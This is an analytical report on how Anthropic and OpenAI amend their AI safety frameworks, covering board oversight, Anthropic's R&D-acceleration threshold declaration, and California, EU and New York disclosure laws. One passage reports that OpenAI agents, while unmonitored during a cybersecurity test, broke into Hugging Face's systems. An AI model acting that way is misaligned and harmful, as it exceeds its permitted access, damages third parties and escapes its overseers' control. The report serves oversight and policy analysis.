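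The July amendment dealt with a different problem. Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much was 10 units of progress a year. The pace would now be 6 units without AI, but it is 12 with it. Under version 3.1, the threshold could be met because AI has doubled the pace. Under version 3.4, the pace would also have to reach 20 units, twice the earlier pace. Anthropic reasoned that AI might only be offsetting a slowdown in this case, so one might expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

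The point about recursive self-improvement is fair, but anything that satisfies the July test also satisfies the April one, because Anthropic kept the old baseline, added another and replaced "could" with "seems likely". The rewording could therefore only delay a declaration. It took effect one week before the date that the August Risk Report covered. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but fine. He expected any leading laboratory to modify its threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, but he wanted a much higher bar for changing rules in response to a pending event.

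### The November declaration

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for investors on 10 November. Earlier that month, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff.

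Under version 3.0, the declaration would probably have come later. That version required that "a model could" double the pace of progress, and Anthropic did not base its decision on any current model. Anthropic might have stretched the wording to cover a model it expected to build, but version 3.1 made this unnecessary by letting it count progress it would "observe or expect". However, version 3.0 used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, and Anthropic believed that progress had already sped up in 2025, mostly for reasons other than AI, so doubling the older, slower pace would have been easier. The need to identify a particular model seems to outweigh the easier baseline, but Anthropic has published too little to be sure.

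Version 3.1 would have allowed the declaration on 10 November or earlier. Whether the July rewording caused a delay depends on the summer's acceleration figures. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

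If 1.97 measures progress against the fastest earlier pace, and progress without AI would have been just 2% slower than that pace, the ratio under version 3.1 would have been slightly above two. Anthropic might then have had to declare the threshold met in August. But if a larger staff and more computing power would have kept progress without AI at or above that pace, the extra baseline made no difference to the result. The July amendment may therefore have delayed the declaration by up to about three months, or not at all.

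METR's other November findings make the declaration look reasonable. In a broader assessment published on the same day as its review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. This suggests that Anthropic was not relying on a remote forecast, but it doesn't settle whether observed progress had already crossed the threshold, because the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole.

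The word "expect" leaves Anthropic considerable freedom over timing, because the policy does not specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it must be. Acceleration was 1.97 in July and AI was contributing more each month, so staff could arguably have expected a doubling in August. Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from sharing forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check what changed between August and November. When management chose to make the forecast may have mattered more than either redefinition.

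In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold instead of amending it to avoid doing so. This counts against Mowshowitz's prediction and gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that the company would report dangers more honestly if doing so did not force it to stop work. Anthropic made the declaration nine days before its shares began trading, but it had legal reasons to warn investors about risks, and the declaration committed it to fairly little.

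### What the declaration requires

The declaration triggers the plans for security, logging, alignment and reporting that Anthropic set out in February. Some of this work was already under way, and the company had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, almost three months early, it also met a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as participants in its bug bounty programmes.

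The policy's stricter requirements (mandatory outside review and conditional promises to delay development) depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold". This definition suited version 3.0, under which Anthropic judged individual models. Since April, however, Anthropic has been able to meet the threshold through its overall pace without naming a model that crosses it, and it did so in November.

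The promises to delay also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop one soon might be enough to trigger them, if the competitive conditions also hold. The review requirement has no such wording. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets unclear passages. In its November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of the declaration. The trustees can avoid the ambiguity by requesting a review of the next Risk Report, whether or not any model counts as highly capable.

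Further amendments seem likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also described several voluntary steps by Anthropic towards these principles, which it hoped "to formalize over time". If Anthropic wrote them into the RSP, it would need the board's consent and the Trust's advice to remove them, but the RSP's amendment rule does not cover promises made only in an essay.

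### Access to the unredacted reports

Before version 3.4, all of Anthropic's regular-clearance staff could read the final Risk Reports without redactions. Now at least 200 employees must receive the full text, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is important to its risk assessment but so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grows.

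The security concern is reasonable, because a report that describes unreleased models or weaknesses in the company's defences would help competitors and thieves, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Even the minimum of 200 readers is a large group to trust with confidential information.

But Anthropic also relies on its employees to check what it tells the public. Under the policy, the large number of staff who see unredacted reports "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the public version omits too much. Employees can object to an omission only if they can see what was left out. The public version of the August report, for example, described acceleration as below a factor of two. METR could work out from the private version that it was 1.97, and thought the public text understated the acceleration.

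The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 readers or which teams they must come from. Management could choose the safety researchers most likely to spot a problem, or it could choose mostly managers who helped write the report. The number also stays fixed as the company grows, so the guaranteed readers would be 10% of a staff of 2,000 but only 4% of 5,000. Requiring the Trust to approve the list would make it harder for management to control who is chosen, without sharing the secrets with more people.

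## OpenAI's board safety committee and the April 2025 revision

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, can change its safety framework without its board's consent. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate approves changes, and the board can reverse them afterwards. The board's Safety and Security Committee can hold back new models but has much less power over the framework.

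### The committee's history and membership

OpenAI's board formed the safety committee on 28 May 2024, as the company was starting to train its next frontier model. The committee's role was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine founding members worked for the company whose practices they were reviewing.

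Two outsiders joined that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI wanted Kolter partly for his research on testing how robust AI models are.

When the review ended in September, the board made the committee independent of management, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman and the other employees left. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had previously made recommendations, also gained the power to delay launches.

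The extent of that power is not entirely clear. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves open whether the committee's four directors could stop a launch alone. In February 2025, OpenAI attributed the power to the committee without mentioning the rest of the board. Kolter described it more modestly in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Managers would find it hard to refuse such a request from directors who oversee them. But if the committee can only ask, it needs the full board's support to stop a release that management refuses to delay.

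The committee has reviewed launches. In 2024, it examined the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether its o1 model was fit for release and the results of the model's safety tests. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He has the kind of technical knowledge that critics say the Trust now lacks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism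 of OpenAI's safety practices.

### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. California's attorney general and OpenAI signed a memorandum setting out that state's conditions (California Attorney General, 2025). A day later, the Delaware Department of Justice announced its own in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

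Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. The one it considers most important requires the new corporation's directors to weigh only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Anthropic's directors have more latitude, since directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two.

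Loosening a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework looks like a safety decision, so a director voting on it should have to ignore how much money it would make the company. But this duty binds directors, and OpenAI's rule does not require them to vote on amendments. The duty would matter mainly if the board considered reversing an amendment.

Other conditions protect the committee's chair. O'Brien reports that the chair, Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. Kolter may attend all the for-profit board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Delaware gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who are not on the for-profit board. Christiano, who is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit board, became the second about seven weeks before that deadline.

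None of the conditions O'Brien describes requires OpenAI to get anyone's consent before changing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". That might cover a decision to strip the committee of its powers, but it probably wouldn't cover a higher threshold for cyberattacks or a shorter list of risks, since neither changes who governs the company. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. If so, the committee's position on amendments remained weak.

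Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff. He thought the commitments could matter a great deal if the board took them seriously, but could also "just be the words on paper". His point about staff applies especially to amendments, because it takes close reading to see what a reworded threshold would allow.

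### The amendment rule

A proposed amendment goes first to the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, makes any final decision needed on the group's position. The group's recommendation then goes through what OpenAI calls its "standard decision-making process", in which the chief executive or a delegate decides.

The committee has a looser role, with "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and require reports and information from the leadership. Under the framework, it cannot reverse an amendment it dislikes. The full board has that power and may also "mandate a revised course of action".

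If staff proposed raising the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous for cyberattacks, and the advisory group recommended against it, Altman could still adopt the change, and it would take effect at once. Kolter's committee might not hear of it beforehand, because the rule sets no deadline for telling the directors. To restore the old threshold, the committee would have to persuade a majority of the board to overrule Altman.

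The committee's right to demand information is more useful than the word "visibility" suggests. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so the committee could find out whether the company's specialists had opposed an amendment. But it would need to know that an amendment was coming and have time to check.

Some important choices do not require amending the framework. The advisory group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm and which inform the thresholds. The framework's list of possible safeguards is only illustrative, so staff can change the actual safeguards without amending the text. The amendment rule does not require OpenAI to publish or list changes, although the company did both in April 2025. A separate document that OpenAI wrote for regulators has its own rule for updates.

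The first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023, gave the committee no role because the committee did not yet exist, but it already left decisions to the leadership and let the board reverse them. Responsibility for maintaining the text changed mainly among staff. In the beta, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for "maintenance of the Preparedness Framework" and for sending the advisory group regular reports with recommended changes. In the 2025 version, OpenAI no longer mentions that team, and the advisory group oversees the framework's design with the head of the safety organisation.

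According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Dissolving the team under the beta framework would have left no one responsible for maintaining the framework, but the 2025 text allows OpenAI to do so without amending anything.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

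OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025. It had a clearer structure and added some new dangers, but it dropped one of the risks covered in the beta and made the conditions for releasing a model more flexible.

The beta treated a model's ability to persuade people as one of its main risk categories, but version 2 removed that category. OpenAI now tracks only abilities that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also argued that many of the solutions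 had to come from society as a whole.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that society had to do part of the work, but thought OpenAI still had to do its own part. He pointed to the beta's highest threshold for persuasion, which described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A model that produced such content could cause severe harm, for example if someone used it on the staff of a power grid or an army. OpenAI's reasoning fits everyday political spin better than it fits the extreme persuasion this threshold covered.

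Instead of removing persuasion from the framework, OpenAI could have made it a research category, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI continues to study the risks in these new categories but does not test for them before every launch. The advisory group reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework. Mowshowitz quoted an assessment by o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended restoring persuasion to at least this level. OpenAI did not do so, though the document it later wrote for regulators covers harmful manipulation.

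The timing invites suspicion because, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent OpenAI models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, and the next level would have blocked a release under the beta. But there is no public evidence that any model was close to that level, and OpenAI applied the same five criteria to its other categories.

The beta rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). Staff could make a model safer and test it again, and release depended on the second result. OpenAI now calls this approach "flawed". A model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but anyone who gets past the refusals can still use those abilities.

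Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. A separate report sets out the safeguards, and OpenAI may release a High model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it dropped the lower levels because they had played no practical part in its work.

The new method seems better as a way of thinking about risk, but it replaces a limit with a judgement. Anyone could check whether a published rating was medium or high, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether safeguards are sufficient. The people who make the final decision are also responsible for the launch. Dropping the lower levels also removed an early signal, because the public could previously see a category move from low to medium before it triggered anything.

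OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would increase the danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. *Fortune* described the clause as a possible way to release a model that presented "critical risk". The wording is somewhat narrower than that, because OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment.

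The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but how much it requires depends on the rival. If a competitor releases a model with no safeguards, almost any safeguards OpenAI keeps will meet it. The main constraint is therefore the condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

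Competitors also affect ordinary launches, though less noticeably. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models and the protections on them. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a set of safeguards look adequate, and OpenAI would not have to announce this unless it also invoked the clause that requires a public statement.

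The revision also tightened the framework. OpenAI made AI that improves itself a separate tracked category and began requiring written reports on safeguards, an idea it noted was similar to Anthropic's. It paid more attention to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Fortune* found experts split over the revision as a whole, with several praising OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearer and much better on the risks from models inside the company, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards. The post also raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

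### Whether the committee reviewed the revision

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee or the board looked at any of the April 2025 changes before they took effect. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked internal teams, outside researchers and industry peers for their contributions and described how the advisory group and the leadership decide on launches, but did not mention the committee or the board. The changelog lists twelve changes but not who approved them.

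The committee had an opportunity to comment on the April 2025 revision. OpenAI had announced in February that an update was coming, and directors who receive regular safety briefings would probably have known at least that it was planned.

A decision from September 2024 gives a more specific reason to think that the committee may have been involved. OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendation to create an integrated safety and security framework with clear criteria for launching models. The framework was to be "approved by the Safety and Security Committee". If the April 2025 text was that framework, the committee should have approved it, though OpenAI's announcement did not mention this. If not, it is unclear what became of the integrated framework. Either way, the amendment rule that OpenAI published in April 2025 does not include the committee's approval power.

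One innocent explanation is that OpenAI meant the committee to approve the overall approach once and leave the details to staff. Another is that the committee did approve version 2 and nobody thought to mention it. Kolter's interview with O'Brien does not settle the matter, since Kolter talked about releases and not the framework's wording.

The interview shows that the committee's interests are wider than the framework. Kolter wanted it to consider how AI models affect people's mental health, which is not one of the framework's tracked risks. The committee could therefore still ask about persuasion on its own initiative after OpenAI had stopped tracking it, but no threshold would oblige the company to act on the answer.

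Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders have little evidence for judging the April revision this way. They can read the old and new texts, but they cannot tell whether any director asked for a change.

### Power over releases and power over the text

The committee has power over releases, but that does not amount to control over the framework. The table shows how differently OpenAI and others have described these two kinds of authority over time.

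| Date | Committee's power over releases | Committee's power over the framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Recommendations to the board | Recommendations on safety processes |
| September 2024 | Can delay a release, with the full board | Approval of a planned integrated framework |
| April 2025 | Can review the leadership's decisions | "Visibility" and a right to information |
| November 2025 | Can "request delays", according to Kolter | No change that Kolter mentioned |

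In one respect, the power to delay releases is stronger than the power to approve changes to the framework. A committee that can delay any launch could hold back a model even if it had passed every test. It could also refuse to clear the next major model until the leadership restored a safeguard it had removed. But this would be a drastic step, because it would delay a valuable product over a change that might not affect that product.

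The framework also affects what the committee knows, because company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations and the framework determines which evaluations staff must run. A director would have little basis for objecting to a model's persuasive abilities if nobody had measured them. Over several years, control of the list of tracked risks may give someone more influence than the power to stop a particular launch.

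Delaying a launch also comes too late for dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's Critical threshold exists because some models may be dangerous while they are still in development. A committee that relies on its power over launches has no obvious way to intervene at that stage, although the full board could order a change of course.

### The yearly review and the first Critical model

OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. The first review was due by 15 April 2026. There is no public sign of its results, and no new version came out that spring. On 28 May, OpenAI published its document for regulators, which said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may well have done the review and found nothing that needed changing, since the promise did not require it to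 tell anyone.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, a different, unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

The break-in exposed a possible gap in the April 2025 version. A model at the High level for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", but a test run is arguably not a deployment. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had mainly monitored large training runs and models its staff were already using, because it considered these the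 most dangerous.

When OpenAI announced the rewritten framework on 18 August, it told Axios and other reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, and not simply a reaction to the break-in. That is believable, since Astra alone would have required an update. The break-in nevertheless led OpenAI to change its practices before it changed the framework's text. OpenAI began to monitor all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet.

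OpenAI made these substantial improvements within weeks because they did not require an amendment to the framework. For the same reason, its leadership could relax them without an amendment, at least until the company writes them into the framework.

Astra posed a harder problem because OpenAI had expected to update its definitions before any model became Critical, and the update was not ready in time. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold under the 2025 definitions. Among other things, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file.

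The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but gives detailed examples only for the High standard. OpenAI therefore had to work out the stricter standard while Astra was still in development. After the two-week pause in training, it continued with smaller runs under tighter controls, then restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical. It is debatable whether this counts as the required halt. The requirement applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until September the company had said only that Astra might have reached it.

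OpenAI concluded that its new protections were sufficient for release. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also limited access to the model's most advanced abilities. These conditions may be sensible, and setting them had much the same effect as an amendment because it settled what a Critical model needs before it can go on sale. OpenAI did not present the decision as an amendment, and it did not mention the advisory group or the committee in its announcement.

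The committee probably considered the launch. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which came out in early September. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his views. Christiano joined only after the release.

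### The unfinished rewrite

There is no public sign that OpenAI had completed the new framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework may be the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a separate document. If OpenAI adopts the proposal, formal safety decisions would extend well into training, which the committee's power to delay releases does not cover.

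California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable. OpenAI had announced the rewrite three months earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted it, though it may affect what the company is willing to promise in writing. If OpenAI committed to monitoring every test and staff later missed one, that commitment could become evidence against the company. But a court or a settlement could also require safeguards that the leadership could not remove by amending the framework. There is no sign so far that the suit has changed the text.

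Also on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR, that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current precautions, from isolated test environments to monitoring after release. Outside assessors could help the committee judge the rewrite by giving it information that does not depend on management, but evaluating safeguards is a different job from approving the rules about them.

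OpenAI has said it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops, but it has not said who will approve the new framework. Under the existing rule, Altman or his delegate would approve it after hearing from the advisory group. The board could ask the committee to vote on it, as OpenAI planned for its integrated framework in 2024, and could also have the new framework require a committee vote on later amendments.

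## Legal duties on framework changes and OpenAI's 2026 governance framework

OpenAI set its own rule for changing its Preparedness Framework. Large AI developers now also have legal duties when they change a safety framework. California's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's on 2 August 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. All three rely on disclosure, and none requires a board to approve changes.

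### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train the models needing the most computing power and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company will update it and what would trigger an update. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

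The company chooses who approves the change. It must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, but the approver could be a management council instead of a board. The 30-day limit lets a company apply a new rule for weeks before outsiders can read it. Anthropic's voluntary rule for the RSP is stricter because it requires publication on or before the day a change takes effect.

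The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act does not define "material modification". A full rewrite surely qualifies, but smaller edits are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic called the RSP's insider exclusion of May 2025 minor. A company that took the same view of such an edit to its legal framework might publish no justification. The Act also sets no standard for a good justification, so a company could meet the duty by writing that a safeguard had become too expensive.

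A company that invented a reason for changing its framework would risk violating the Act, which bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

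California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to a company that fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework. So if a company's framework requires board approval for changes and managers skip the vote, the state could sue. The company could still lawfully remove the requirement by following its existing amendment rule and publishing its reasons.

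### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and reproduces the Code on its website.

The Code's rules on framework changes are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models. A company that signs up must record every framework update, material or not, in a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed and gives a version number and date. It must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access within five business days of the update being "confirmed".

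An update is confirmed when it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The Code implies that somebody approves each update but lets the company decide who. The framework must explain how the company determines that an update is confirmed. If a company gives its chief executive the power to approve updates, the five days start when the chief executive approves the update.

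The Code requires a company to assign oversight of its risk management to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. A board committee can fill this role. The committee must oversee how the company assesses and reduces risks, but it does not have to vote on the framework's text. The chapter comes closest to board approval in its lighter rules for smaller companies, which suggest that the board might approve the regular assessment of the framework.

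That assessment is due every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework no longer works or that staff are not following it. It must list any breaches since the last assessment and the reasons for them. The list would help a director judging an amendment see whether the company had recently broken the rules it wants to change. In 2024, Anthropic changed several RSP rules that it had just failed to follow.

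The EU also limits how a company can amend its framework. Under the Code, a framework must be at least "state of the art" and cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company could therefore get its board's approval, publish its reasons and still breach the Code by loosening its framework too far. The California Act mostly requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, whatever the approach is.

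The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies only have to publish a summary of the framework and its updates, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The Commission can request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that missed a deadline in the Code could argue that it had met its legal duties another way.

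### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rules on changes almost word for word. Large developers must review their frameworks yearly and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

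The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Under this Act too, a company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act.

New York adds a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts with this office, but they don't need its consent to change their frameworks. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the Act.

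| Regime | Review of the framework | Disclosure of a change | Board approval | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yearly | New text and justification within 30 days, if material | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code | Every 12 months, or sooner if problems arise | Full text to the AI Office within five business days of approval, with a changelog | Not required, but a board or independent body must oversee risk management | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
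| New York, from 2027 | Yearly | New text and justification within 30 days, if material | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet these requirements. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Act. For the EU, it is the public summary of a "Safety & Security Framework", which suggests that the AI Office has a fuller version. OpenAI might therefore change details in the fuller version that the public text omits.

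Under OpenAI's rule, these people and groups may propose an update:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the head of safety systems
- the head of preparedness
- the chief information security officer
- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- executive leadership

OpenAI's legal department, working with other staff, oversees the update process for the governance framework and determines which changes it needs to stay adequate and current. It also chooses what to consider in the yearly assessment, such as new laws, more capable models or incidents elsewhere in the industry. This makes sense for a document whose main purpose is compliance, but lawyers will mainly check whether a new text satisfies the law, not whether the safeguards work, as a safety specialist would. Every change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the Safety Advisory Group. The group can propose changes to the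 governance framework, but the rule doesn't guarantee it a say on changes that others propose.

OpenAI commits that material updates "will be presented" to its Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". The committee is part of OpenAI's board and can hold back model releases. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI also publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of a material update, matching California's deadline.

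The framework's "Update and approval process" section does not say who approves updates. The general counsel or the chief executive probably approves them. The fuller EU version may be more specific, since the Code requires a company to explain how it confirms an update.

### How presentation differs from approval

The rule does not require the directors to see an update before it takes effect. Suppose that on 1 June OpenAI's legal department finished an update that raised the level of ability at which a model needs stronger protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI could start using the new text that day, present it to the committee on 20 June and publish its reasons on 1 July. If the rule required approval, OpenAI would have to wait for the directors to vote before using the new text.

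The committee could still hold back a future release, and the full board could tell management to restore the old text, but either would be acting after the change was already in use.

The Irish directors have a different reason to object. Their company is the one responsible in the EU, so a change that breached the AI Act could expose it to a fine. OpenAI also assigns them oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". But its framework doesn't give them a veto, and a parent company can normally appoint and replace its subsidiary's directors.

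Even so, the governance framework's rule improves on the Preparedness Framework because it requires management to bring material updates to the directors. The Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but the committee might have to find out about an amendment for itself.

The weak point is the word "material", which determines whether the directors see an update and whether the public gets reasons for it. OpenAI does not define the term or specify who applies it, though the legal department seems likely to, since it runs the process. One wrong judgement could therefore remove both checks. The EU's rules offer some protection because the AI Office must receive every update.

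### Why OpenAI has two documents

OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The company says this framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The governance framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

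The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the persuasion risks that OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025. The EU Code lists this risk, so OpenAI could not drop it from its compliance document while claiming to follow the Code. The coverage is thin so far. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and lists levels of dangerous ability only for the other three risks.

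OpenAI may also have two documents to limit its legal liability, though it does not give this as a reason. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has an incentive to put only what the law requires in the legal document and its more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI says the governance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
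|---|---|---|
| Who manages changes | Safety Advisory Group | Legal department |
| Who approves changes | Chief executive or delegate | Not named |
| Role of the board committee | Visibility and a right to information | Sees material updates |
| Other directors | Full board can reverse a change | Irish subsidiary's board sees material updates |
| Publication of changes | Not required by the amendment rule | Within 30 days, with reasons, if material |

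### What happens if OpenAI changes only one

The two documents overlap, so a change to one can leave them in conflict. In both, for example, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices with biological or chemical threats. If OpenAI changed the baseline to 2026 only in the Preparedness Framework, a model could fall below that framework's High threshold but still reach the matching level, Tier 2, in the governance framework.

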